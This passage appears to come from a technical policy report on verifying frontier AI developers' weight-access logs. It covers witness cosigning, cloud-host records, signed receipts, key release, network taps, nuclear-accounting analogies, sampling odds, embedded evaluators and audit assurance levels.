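The calculation assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. If the regulator requires three cosignatures from its own list of four, and the partner requires three from another list of four with no witnesses in common, a split view can succeed even if all eight witnesses are honest. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes a system in which the authority whose statements need cosigning chooses its own witnesses and publishes the list. That works against somebody who steals the authority's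 key. For a weight-access log, the regulators and partners should agree on one list.

The witness count must also include only parties that could be dishonest independently of one another. Malkhi and Reiter note that an attacker may be able to capture several servers at once if they share an administrator, hardware or software. If one cloud company runs two of the eight witnesses, a 5-of-8 rule fails if that company is dishonest. They propose counting groups instead of machines. With five organisations, at most one of them dishonest, readers should require cosignatures from four organisations, no matter how many machines each runs. A flaw in the software shared by transparency.dev's 15 witness devices could also affect all of them.

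Larger witness groups can tolerate more dishonest members. Syta and colleagues combined the cosignatures of more than 8,000 simulated witnesses into one short signature in about two seconds. They also calculated that with more than 3,000 witnesses, up to 1,000 could conspire without being able to produce a split view. But someone has to decide who may join such a large group, because otherwise the developer could enrol thousands of its own witnesses under false names. A weight-access log probably has only a few dozen candidates that a regulator would accept.

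### Comparing checkpoints afterwards

A quorum stops readers from accepting a false version of the log. Readers who are willing to detect a false version later need fewer honest parties. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel argue in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* that one honest observer is enough to detect observable faults, even if 90% of the computers are faulty, provided the evidence reaches it. They add that detection isn't enough when the harm is serious and can't be undone. A regulator should therefore insist on the quorum before permitting a model's release, but a partner checking last year's record could rely on comparing checkpoints.

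Engineers call this exchange of checkpoints between readers gossip. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, designed a way for web browsers to do it through the websites they visit. Each browser keeps the longest checkpoint it has seen and sends it to the next website, which replies with its own. If the two checkpoints have the same length but different root hashes, they prove that the log has shown different versions. If the lengths differ, the browser and the website both ask the log for a consistency proof. A dishonest log can ignore the request. Chuat and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves no tangible evidence, so they have other participants ask the log independently to strengthen the suspicion.

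The readers of a weight-access log are a handful of regulators and partners who can email one another, but they face the same difficulty. The regulator's version lacks entry 480, so it will usually be one entry shorter than the partner's, and the developer can refuse to reconcile the two. One solution is to require a checkpoint at every thousandth entry, which means four or five a day at three accesses a minute. Any two readers will then hold checkpoints of the same length, and if the developer has shown them different versions, comparing the checkpoints will prove it without the developer's help.

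The developer should not be able to tell which readers compare checkpoints, because it could then show false versions only to the others. In a second design by Chuat and colleagues, participants pass along two checkpoints together with the consistency proof between them, so the recipient usually doesn't have to contact the log. In their simulation of web traffic, this reduced the extra requests to the log from 8.6% of connections to about 0.006%. When the readers are companies, contracts matter more, because a developer could use a confidentiality clause to forbid its partners from showing their checkpoints to anyone. Partners should refuse such a clause.

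### What an omission leaves behind

Two signed checkpoints of the same length with different roots show that the developer's key signed two conflicting versions of the log. Anyone who has the developer's public key can verify both signatures and see the contradiction, without knowing what the entries say or trusting the person who found them. Haeberlen and colleagues call a log that doesn't match its owner's signed hashes a signed confession. They distinguish between exposing a computer, which requires proof, and suspecting it, for instance because it doesn't answer. Conflicting checkpoints don't establish which version is true, and the developer may claim that somebody stole its key.

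If the developer never logs the transfer on 3 March, it signs no contradictory statements. The regulator can read the whole log and confirm that it has no entry for the transfer, but the log would look the same if the transfer had never happened. To prove the omission, he needs evidence from outside the developer's control that the transfer took place.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that guarantees detection only of faults whose effects an honest computer has observed. If a storage computer falsely reports that its disk is full, for example, no other computer can check the claim without seeing the disk. Each computer must log every message it sends and attach a short proof that the message is the latest entry in its log, so a recipient can detect an unlogged message immediately. Applied to weights, this would expose an unlogged transfer to an honest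 partner, but not a copy between two of the developer's own servers, because that copy sends no message to anyone outside.

PeerReview can also catch some false entries. The auditor takes a copy of the program that the suspect computer should be running, feeds it the logged inputs, and checks whether it produces the logged outputs. This works because the program always gives the same output for the same input. A company's staff decide for themselves when to load the weights and why, so a reviewer of a weight-access log can't rerun their decisions from March to see whether there should have been a fourth copy.

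An honest developer falsely accused of leaving an access out of its log is also worse off than an honest computer in PeerReview, which can always defend itself by producing its log and answering any challenge. The developer can't prove that there were no accesses beyond those it recorded, so the accusation shouldn't succeed without outside evidence, however suspicious the regulator is.

### Witnesses the developer cannot control

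Under the 6-of-8 rule, the developer needs four dishonest witnesses to produce a split view. It could look for witnesses it controls, such as a subsidiary, or witnesses that would lose money if the truth came out. It could also replace existing witnesses with new ones, which wouldn't have to be dishonest.

A new witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with. According to a participant in the Sigsum discussion, a witness's claim that the log only grows is trivial the first time the witness sees the log. If the developer deletes entry 480 and then appoints a new witness, that witness will cosign the altered log in good faith. If its predecessor cosigned the original, the two have together endorsed both versions, just as a single dishonest witness would. Each replaced witness therefore counts towards d in the condition above. Under a 5-of-8 rule, the developer could rewrite its history by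 replacing two witnesses at the right time.

To prevent this, each departing witness should give its last checkpoint to its successor, and the regulators and partners should approve every replacement. Syta and colleagues expect a witness list to remain valid for three years or more. In their system, each combined signature records which witnesses were missing. If the same two witnesses are repeatedly absent, the developer may be having ordinary network trouble, or it may have stopped sending checkpoints to witnesses that would reject them. The regulator can ask those witnesses.

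A cloud company that hosts the weights and has invested in the developer would be hard for the developer to command or replace. But it would lose money if a misstatement became public, and it may have supplied the data center for the fourth copy. If the copy had gone to a competing cloud company, the host would have strong reason to expose the transfer. Readers can't know in advance which kind of misstatement they will face, so they should treat the host as potentially dishonest and give more weight to its own records of what its machines did than to its cosignature.

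A rival laboratory has a better incentive as a witness, since it would gain from exposing the developer. Syta and colleagues suggest that certificate authorities could similarly cosign one another's certificates. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel warn in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that competitors may be reluctant to cooperate and share information, but a witness needs only checkpoints and proofs. These would still show the rival how quickly the log is growing, which might hint at a coming launch. The rival could refuse to cosign out of spite, but a rule requiring cosignatures from only six of eight witnesses can tolerate that. It can't forge a checkpoint without the developer's key.

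A rival laboratory that cosigns the log may share the developer's interests. If every laboratory cosigns for the others, each has a reason to overlook a split view and expect the same favour in return, particularly if they all object to the limit on copies. Two laboratories that cosign for each other should therefore count as a single group. A rival would also make a poor reviewer, because it would learn from the entries where the weights are and who works with them.

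An auditor hired by the developer is the weakest of the four candidates. Crosby and Wallach imagine independent accounting firms checking the logs of their corporate customers. Such a firm depends for its fees on the developer it is checking, and the developer can choose another firm when the contract ends. The regulator could instead choose the firm, pay it from a levy on developers, and appoint it for a fixed term that the developer can't shorten. Corrupting a witness is also harder than corrupting a reviewer, because a reviewer can claim to have missed a suspicious entry, whereas a witness has to override its software and sign a checkpoint that the software rejected.

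Of the possible witnesses, a regulator is the hardest for the developer to command, pay or replace. It would also have its own record of every checkpoint the developer sent it, though it would still need to compare checkpoints with others to find a split view. But its government may want the developer to succeed, or one of that government's agencies may be secretly using the fourth copy. Syta and colleagues raise a similar concern that governments might coerce software companies into signing compromised updates. A partner in another country would therefore have reason to want a second regulator, from a different government, on the list.

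The eight witnesses might be the cloud host, the hired auditor, two rival laboratories, the regulators of two countries, an insurer and a university. A 5-of-8 rule fails if the host and the auditor both side with the developer. Under a 6-of-8 rule, the developer would need two more witnesses, such as the two laboratories. Under a 7-of-8 rule, it would need six in all, so two of the remaining four would also have to help.

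## Checking a developer's record against evidence it does not control

The developer can leave the 3 March transfer out of its log or enter it as a routine backup, no matter how many witnesses cosign. Only a second record of the same event, kept by someone independent of the developer, can contradict the log. Sending terabytes of weights abroad tends to create such records, because another company may own the storage, the file passes through network equipment that an outsider can monitor, and the data center at the other end receives it. A regulator can also require that an outside party release a key before anyone can open the weights.

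### The cloud host's records

Developers often keep weights on a cloud company's machines. When a program reads a weight file from the cloud company's storage service, the company can record the account, the file, the number of bytes, the time and the network address that received the data. If it also keeps the decryption keys, it can record each request for one. The regulator compares these records with the developer's log. A read with no matching entry suggests an omission. If the data went to Singapore but the entry names Virginia, that suggests the entry is false.

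Amazon's cloud service, for example, already records requests to its key service by default, but it records reads of individual files only if the customer turns this on and pays for it. The regulator should therefore make this recording a condition of the developer's permission to operate, and should collect the records directly from the host. Otherwise, the developer could turn the recording off when it wanted to hide a read. The host should also send witnesses a signed checkpoint of its own records every day. Once they have cosigned it, the host can't delete any of those records for the developer without being noticed.

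Matching the two lists takes preparation. Software reads a large file in pieces and repeats any read that fails, so a single load of the weights may appear in the host's records as thousands of reads. The host may also copy files without being asked, to protect against disk failures. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a tamper-evident record of a language model's whole lifecycle, with identifiers shared between organisations so that an auditor can follow the model from one company to the next. For weight access, the developer's software could attach the log entry's number to every request it sends the host. All the reads in one load would then carry the same number, and a read without one would be easy to spot.

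The host can record only what its own services handle. If the developer rents whole machines and copies the weights from their internal disks, the host sees network traffic but no file reads. If the developer owns the building, there is no host to keep records. Key requests also undercount copies, because a program can request a file's key once and then decrypt any number of copies. If the host is helping to hide the fourth copy, its invoices may still reveal the copy. Cloud companies commonly charge for data that leaves their network, and a host that deletes the read from its storage records may forget to remove the charge.

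### Receipts from whoever takes delivery

A partner that receives a copy can make its own record of the transfer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a system of this kind for AI agents, whose operators usually keep the only record of what the agents did. In its protocol, Sello, each online service that an agent calls signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a witnessed log. The agent and its operator never hold the service's key, so they can't forge or edit the receipt.

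For a weight transfer, the receiving data center would hash the file, record its size and sender, and publish a signed receipt in a log that the developer doesn't run. A receipt with no matching entry in the developer's log would be strong evidence of an omission, because the receiver signed it and the witnesses' cosignatures show that it existed by a given date.

Two details of Sello carry over well. The service encrypts the receipt to the owner's key, which Figuera puts inside a signed token that the agent can't alter. Otherwise, a dishonest agent could supply the wrong key and the owner would never be able to read the receipt. In the same way, the receiving data center should get the regulator's key from the regulator, not from the developer. To decide whether a stolen key might have produced a receipt, Sello uses the time at which the log added the receipt, not the time written in it.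 Somebody who steals the receiver's key therefore can't backdate a receipt to before the theft. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a receipt took up 467 bytes and less than half a millisecond of computing, so neither storage nor computing time is an obstacle.

The weaknesses carry over too. Figuera's most basic limitation is that an agent that calls no services produces no receipts, so its owner can't tell whether it did nothing or acted elsewhere. Like the inclusion proofs that partners can demand, receipts therefore miss copies that stay inside the company and transfers to a data center whose operator wants to keep them secret. Figuera counters collusion by using many independent services, all of which would also have to lie, but a transfer of weights may involve only one.

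An operator can also hide receipts without altering any. A regulator who asks the receipt log for everything signed in March might get ten valid receipts when there are twenty, and could not tell from those ten that others were missing. The regulator can avoid this by downloading the whole log, or by requiring the flags that Crosby and Wallach attach to each hash, which would show whether a list is complete.

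Figuera acknowledges that no services had adopted his protocol in 2026, because they gain nothing by issuing receipts. Fewer companies receive frontier weights, and they have a better reason to issue receipts. If the weights later leak, an honest company can use its receipts to show which copies it had and when it got them. The developer's contract with the regulator could also forbid transfers to anyone who refuses to sign receipts.

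### Keys that wait for the log

Receipts and host records reveal an omission only after the weights have been copied. Requiring a log entry before anyone gets a decryption key could prevent some omissions. A developer can enforce this rule itself to defend against intruders, but a dishonest developer would ignore it, so someone else has to hold the key.

The computer scientist Mark Ryan described the core of such a system in *Making Decryption Accountable* (2017). A tamper-resistant device holds the decryption key and stores the root hash of a log of decryption requests. The device decrypts only when it receives an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof from the root it stored last time. For weights, the device should also require cosignatures from six of the eight witnesses, since the developer could otherwise satisfy it with a private version of the log. A release would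 then work as follows:

```
1  A server on cluster B asks for the key to copy 2 of the weights.
2  The developer logs the request as entry 480 and signs a checkpoint.
3  Six of the eight witnesses cosign the checkpoint.
4  The server sends the key holder entry 480, its inclusion proof
   and the cosigned checkpoint.
5  The key holder checks all three, and checks that nobody has already
   used entry 480 to obtain a key.
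6  The key holder encrypts its part of the key so that only that server
   can open it, and records the release.
```

Step 5 stops the developer from obtaining several keys with one entry. Each copy should also have a different key, so that the key to copy 2 doesn't open copy 4. The key holder, which might be the regulator or a company it appoints, doesn't need to be able to open the weights itself. The developer can split each key into two parts that are useless separately, keep one and give the key holder the other. Someone who robbed the key holder would then get only half of each key.

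This arrangement catches a developer that takes an encrypted copy abroad and needs a key to use it, but not one that kept an unencrypted copy from the start. During training, the weights were in the memory of the developer's own chips before anybody encrypted them, and it could have saved them then. Preventing this takes hardware that encrypts the weights before they leave the training chips, and an outsider able to check that hardware. A server that receives a key also has the unencrypted weights in its memory afterwards, and can pass them on unless similar hardware prevents it.

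Servers can't load the model while too many witnesses are offline, so the key holder will need an emergency procedure. A dishonest developer could abuse this procedure, so the key holder should report each emergency release to the regulator the same day.

### Hashing the traffic that leaves the building

A developer can avoid the host's services and choose a friendly receiver, but a large transfer still has to leave the data center. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposes a way to check such traffic without reading it. He has in mind an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, that each assume the other will cheat if it can do so in secret.

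Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, hash it in pieces and send only the hashes to the regulator. The developer keeps the traffic and a list that labels each stretch of hashes, for example as an answer to a customer or a file download. It can recompute the hashes to confirm that the taps send nothing else. The regulator later picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to feed the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers in its own building. The group includes machines the developer trusts and machines the regulator trusts, which release a result only if they agree. They check that the traffic matches its hashes and its label. If the traffic is labelled as an answer to a customer, they rerun the model on the recorded question to see whether it gives that answer.

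Suppose a site sends out 200 terabytes on 3 March, and 2 terabytes of this is a copy of the weights labelled as customers' answers. One piece in a hundred is therefore mislabelled. If the regulator picks 300 pieces at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is mislabelled, and re-running the model would show that it couldn't have produced those bytes.

The developer might try to send the weights past the taps, for example by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks limiting such hidden channels to less than a few kilobits a second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That limit is enough to protect weights, because a 2-terabyte file would take about 500 years to send at one kilobit a second. Disks carried out in a suitcase are a greater danger. The taps would miss them, so his design relies on guards, cameras and records of who enters and leaves.

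The taps would also miss copying inside the building. By default, Cankaya puts them on the links that carry questions, answers and file transfers to and from the servers, rather than on the links between servers and storage, which carry far more traffic and are harder to tap. This gap matters more if the regulator limits the number of copies than if it limits sites. A data center that the developer never declared would have no taps.

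Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps, but nobody has built Cankaya's whole system, which he presents as a working draft for experts to correct. He thinks companies and governments would accept it only if it cost less than a tenth of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth.

### Nuclear material accounts

The closest precedent for checking a suspect's own records is nuclear material accounting. Each state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons must run a national system to account for its uranium and plutonium, under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify the accounts. These accounts help the state find out whether an employee or a criminal has stolen material. The inspectors also use them to check whether the state itself has diverted material to weapons.

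An operator divides each plant into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. At intervals, often once a year, it measures everything in the area and compares the total with its records:

```
plutonium at the last count        100.0 kg
received since                    + 40.0
shipped out since                 − 35.0
expected now                       105.0
found now                          104.2
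unaccounted for                      0.8 kg
```

Some difference is normal, since material sticks to pipes and no instrument is exact, but an insider can exploit this. In 1992 Yuri Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small portions. The plant's accounts allowed for processing losses of a few percent. He lost less than that and stole the difference, and police caught him by chance. A patient researcher's copies might similarly fit within a standing approval.

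Unlike Smirnov, a state can falsify the accounts. If it removes 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb, it can change the recorded contents of the containers so that nothing seems missing. The inspectors therefore weigh containers, measure their radiation, and send small samples to the agency's own laboratories. They put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms to show whether anybody has touched the material between visits. They also calculate two figures, the amount unaccounted for in the operator's books and the difference between the operator's measurements and their own. Passing the theft off as a processing loss raises the first figure, while falsifying the recorded contents of containers keeps the first figure low but raises the second.

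Independent measurements can expose a false account, as they did with North Korea. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment. Plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and the proportions of the two in the inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions over several years. The samples did not establish how much plutonium it had. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

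A state can also account correctly for its declared material while running an undeclared programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme alongside the facilities they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to more sites in the states that accept it. An unlogged copy of the weights at an undeclared data center poses the same problem and is easier to hide, because it needs no mine or enrichment plant.

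The comparison has one serious flaw. Plutonium moved from a declared plant to a secret site leaves the plant with less, but copying weights leaves the original in place. A regulator could find the expected copy at each of three approved sites and still not know whether a fourth exists elsewhere. A weights account should therefore balance transfers instead of stocks. If the developer's log lists four transfers of a 2-terabyte model in June, but the host's meter records 10 terabytes leaving storage that holds only that model, the unexplained 2 terabytes match the size of one more copy.

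### How many events to compare

The regulator may not be able to compare every event, particularly if each comparison means visiting a site or re-running a model. Cankaya gives the formula for a random sample. If a share p of events is missing from the log and the regulator checks n of them, the chance that he finds at least one gap is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose that the developer has left out 5% of the events that its host recorded:

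```
20 events    1 − 0.95^20  =  64%
60 events    1 − 0.95^60  =  95%
```

The chances fall quickly when fewer events are missing:

| Events missing from the log | 20 checked | 60 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% | 95% |

These figures assume that the host's list is honest and includes the events the developer left out, since sampling can't find events that both records omit. The regulator must draw his sample from the host's list, because a sample of log entries can only contain events the developer logged. He must pick at random, and only after witnesses have cosigned a checkpoint covering the period. Otherwise the developer could add the missing entries before he checks for them. The formula also assumes that he recognises every unlogged event he draws,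 which is false if the developer can pass off the entry for one read as the entry for another.

The least realistic assumption is that the developer omits 5% of events, because a developer with one secret to keep has no reason to omit so many. The IAEA faces the same difficulty and works backwards from the amount of material that matters. If there are N containers and a state would have to empty d of them to get enough plutonium for a bomb, inspectors need to check about N × (1 − b^(1/d)) containers, where b is the chance they will accept of finding none of the empty ones. With 100 containers of 2 kilograms each, the state would have to empty four to get 8 kilograms, so checking 44 containers gives inspectors about a 90% chance of finding an empty one.

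The same formula applies to weights. At three accesses a minute, the host records 4,320 events a day. If the model is stored in 20 files, the secret copy on 3 March accounts for 20 of those events, or about 0.5%. A sample of 60 events has about a 24% chance of including at least one of them, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 600. If the host records the whole copy as one event, the chance with a sample of 60 falls to 1.4%.

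A regulator with both lists in electronic form should therefore have software compare all 4,320 events, which takes little time, and save random sampling for checks that people or expensive computers must do. Those checks should focus on events that could break the agreement, such as transfers between sites and releases of keys. If there are 100 of these in a month and the developer has left out five, a sample of 60 has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

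A modest chance of discovery may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya draws on a result in cryptography about cheats who want to stay hidden, which holds that cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the cost of getting caught, exceeds the gain. If the fourth copy is worth $50 million to the developer and discovery would cost it $200 million, a 25% chance of discovery removes the profit. With 5% of events missing, six comparisons would be enough to reach that chance. The deterrent is weaker if the developer expects to pass off a gap as a technical fault, because discovery would then cost it less.

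### What an entry needs, and how to open one

These comparisons work only if the entries contain what the outside records contain. Each entry should give the hash of every weight file involved, since the host and the receiver can compute the same hash from the file they handled. It should also state how many copies exist after the event and where they are. This keeps a running count, so a developer that hides a copy must falsify every later entry too. Both sides of a transfer should sign its entry. Each entry should name the version of the definition of "access" in force, so that nobody can judge an old entry by a newer, narrower definition.

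A fingerprint doesn't reveal that two slightly different files are essentially the same model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a related trick, in which a developer gives evaluators one version of a model to test and then releases another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. But a developer that wants to hide a copy will register it under a new identifier, so somebody has to compare how the models behave. If two supposedly different models give nearly the same probabilities for the next word on thousands of test questions, they are probably copies of each other.

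The developer will not want to show a regulator everything in its log, which includes employees' names, the locations of the weights and the timing of new products. It doesn't have to. The developer can hash each field of an entry separately, together with a random value, and then hash the results together to make the entry's hash in the tree:

```
f1 = H(r1, file fingerprint)        f4 = H(r4, copies and places)
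f2 = H(r2, employee)                f5 = H(r5, definition in force)
f3 = H(r3, destination)
entry hash = H(f1, f2, f3, f4, f5)
```

If the regulator wants to know where the weights went in entry 480, the developer sends him the destination, r3 and the other four hashes. He computes f3 from the destination and r3, then computes the entry hash from all five hashes, and uses an inclusion proof to check that the entry hash is in the cosigned tree. He learns the destination but not the employee's name. The developer can't give a partner a different destination, because both answers would have to produce the same f3.

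The regulator can use this method for surprise checks, since he can demand any entry and the developer can't change it after he asks. Under Cankaya's rules, a developer fails the check outright if it can't produce the data behind a hash, while a result that doesn't match when the model is re-run calls for an investigation. The first rule should apply to log entries too. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide could avoid the check by saying it had lost the random value for entry 480.

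### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outside records cover only activity that involves another party. A fourth copy made by the developer's own staff, on its own machines, may leave no trace outside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Weeks later, six companies signed a White House document that, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

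UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has since given six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic likened the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks.

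OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can report that OpenAI refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

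These evaluators work inside the company and could notice what a log leaves out, though none of them has the job of counting copies of the weights. An evaluator might see the name of an unfamiliar data center in a list of servers, or hear an engineer complain about a slow connection to it. He could then ask the regulator to check the host's records for that site. Hearing nothing is weaker evidence that no such site exists, because an evaluator works mostly with systems and colleagues that the developer chose to show him.

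The evaluator should also be able to choose which entries to examine without the developer knowing in advance. If the evaluator searches the log on the developer's laptop, the developer may be able to see what the search is for. Google has tried a partial solution for model tests. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports a 2026 pilot in which Google couldn't see the questions that an outside evaluator put to its model. A similar arrangement could hide which log entries an evaluator opens.

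An evaluator's independence matters as much as its access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Employees must also feel free to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened employees may not tell an evaluator about a copy of the weights that the log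 omits.

Bringing in evaluators also gives more people access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence institute RUSI, lists theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose among the risks of admitting outsiders. The log should record evaluators' accesses like anybody else's, and their permissions should expire when the assessment ends.

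### Audits graded by whether the company could deceive them

An auditor's report on the weights is worth little unless readers know what kind of deception it could have detected. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could detect even a rich and determined company that tried to deceive them. The paper covers AI safety in general, but each level implies an answer about the copy sent abroad on 3 March:

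| Level | How the auditors work | Would they find the fourth copy? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months, mostly with documents and statements from the company | No, since intentional concealment defeats this level |
| 2 | Several months, drawing on samples of logs, interviews and their own tests | Only by luck, since they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| 3 | Several years, with access to all systems and continuous monitoring | Probably, unless somebody has compromised the monitoring or the host is helping to hide it |
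| 4 | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections, verified hardware and tamper-evident logs | Very likely, unless the developer uses a method nobody foresaw |

The fourth level includes a tamper-evident log, but only alongside inspections and hardware checks. Brundage and colleagues also list rewards for whistleblowers who report undeclared computing or theft. Such reports could reveal a copy that left no outside record. They borrowed the standard for this level from arms control.

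Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at either level would miss a developer that deliberately hides a copy. The third level appears very difficult today and the fourth infeasible, though they thought the fourth might be ready by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and several million dollars a year at the top two. Companies could easily afford this, but the harder problem is that the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet. Illinois will require large developers to commission outside audits starting in 2028, and an audit summary that leaves out the level could therefore give partners false confidence.

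### When the records disagree

The developer should be the first to hear of a suspected theft, because it is the victim and can stop the thief. But if an outside record contradicts the developer's own, the regulator or partner should hear first, because a warning would give a guilty developer time to delete the copy, agree on a story with the data center abroad and find a technical excuse for the missing log entry. Hosts often promise to tell customers about official requests for their data, so the hosting contract should include an exception for these cases.

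The regulator should first ask the host, the receiver and the key holder to preserve their records. He should then demand that the developer open the entries around 3 March, mixed with random others so that it can't tell which event he is asking about. If its answers don't explain the gap, the key holder should stop releasing keys for new copies and the hosts should block transfers of weights out of approved sites. Servers that have already loaded the model can keep running, so customers need not notice.

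Next, inspectors should recount the copies at every approved site on the same day, because a developer could otherwise move an extra copy from site to site ahead of them. Nuclear inspectors sometimes visit several facilities at once because an operator could borrow material from one to fill a gap in another. A developer could also delete the extra copy and restore it later from a backup. To check that a machine has no hidden copy, inspectors could use a method that Cankaya discusses. They fill all its memory and disks with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces back within a time too short for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. This takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks.

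Once the evidence is safe and the recount has begun, the regulator should tell the developer about the contradictory record and give it a short deadline to reply. The contradiction may have an innocent explanation, such as an automatic backup by the host that nobody at the developer knew about.

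## When a mismatch appears and its cause is unknown

A regulator or security team usually starts with a mismatch, such as a consistency proof that fails overnight, rather than a suspect. The cause could be an intruder, an employee, the developer's management or a faulty disk. A wrong guess can do harm, because the developer should be the first to hear of a theft but not of its own misstatement.

### What each mismatch could mean

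| Mismatch | Intruder | Insider | Developer | Plain fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed consistency proof | Rewrote entries to hide his accesses | Did the same, if he runs the log server | Rewrote its own history | Staff restored an old backup, or a memory error damaged a stored hash |
| Gap in a machine's sequence numbers | Blocked or deleted entries | Filtered them out, if he runs the log server | Told staff to drop them | The network lost them |
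| Access without an approval | Used a stolen account | Took more than he had permission for | Bypassed its own procedure | An approval expired, or a crashed job ran again |
| Outside evidence with no entry | Switched off the logging, or used a stolen key | Filtered out the entry, or found a route the log doesn't cover | Never logged the access | The host made an automatic backup |

None of the four mismatches identifies a culprit, but each makes some causes more likely. A failed consistency proof is more likely to come from a fault, or from an intruder who didn't know about the witnesses, than from a dishonest developer. The developer knows that the witnesses hold the old checkpoint, and it could have left the entry out instead of rewriting the log. An access without an approval also makes the developer a less likely cause, because it could have written itself an approval. The mismatch that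 a dishonest developer can't prevent is outside evidence of an access that has no log entry. These inferences assume that a dishonest developer would be competent, but a careless one could cause any of the four.

Two mismatches at the same moment say more than either alone. Suppose machine 7 skips a number, and that the host's records show a transfer between sites under way at the time. If there are 1,200 such transfers a year and each takes 10 minutes, an innocent gap would coincide with one about 2.3% of the time. A gap that a thief made to hide a transfer would always coincide with one. Suppose also that only one gap in about a thousand is a thief's work, and that one honest transfer in 200 lacks an approval:

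```
odds of theft before any other evidence    1 : 1,000
gap coincides with a transfer              × 1/0.023  →  44 : 1,000      (4%)
the transfer has no approval               × 200      →  8,800 : 1,000   (90%)
```

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an investigator should neither accuse anyone over a single coincidence nor close the case after finding one innocent explanation. The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. A large transfer can overload the network and cause the gap, and then the coincidence is much weaker evidence.

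### A log that failed because of one wrong bit

Certificate logs provide the best record of how often innocent faults look like tampering. Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate monitor Cert Spotter, counted 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. His *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists causes that include unsuitable databases and software that promised to add certificates faster than it could. One failure followed a security compromise. He could not establish the cause of four, and attributed none to a dishonest operator.

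Some of these faults produced the same evidence that cheating would. In 2016 an operator reused a log's signing key for a test log, so two conflicting histories carried valid signatures from the same key. In 2020 an operator connected a test log to a live system and got inconsistent checkpoints. If a developer blames a mismatch on a test log, investigators should open entries from both versions. A genuine test log should contain test data, so a copy of the real log with one transfer missing is hard to explain as a test. Ayer's count is a poor guide to how often a developer with a secret would cheat, because certificate logs are public and their operators have less to hide.

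Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) describes the failure of Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. Ayer's monitor raised an alert at 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021. It had downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed their root, which did not match the root the log had signed for that length. Google's monitoring had also detected problems. By the end of the day, Ayer had traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree.

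DigiCert reported the next day that the entry had changed by one bit before the log signed the checkpoint. Ayer tested this by flipping each of the 256 bits in the entry's correct hash, one at a time. One of the altered hashes was in the tree and led to the signed root.

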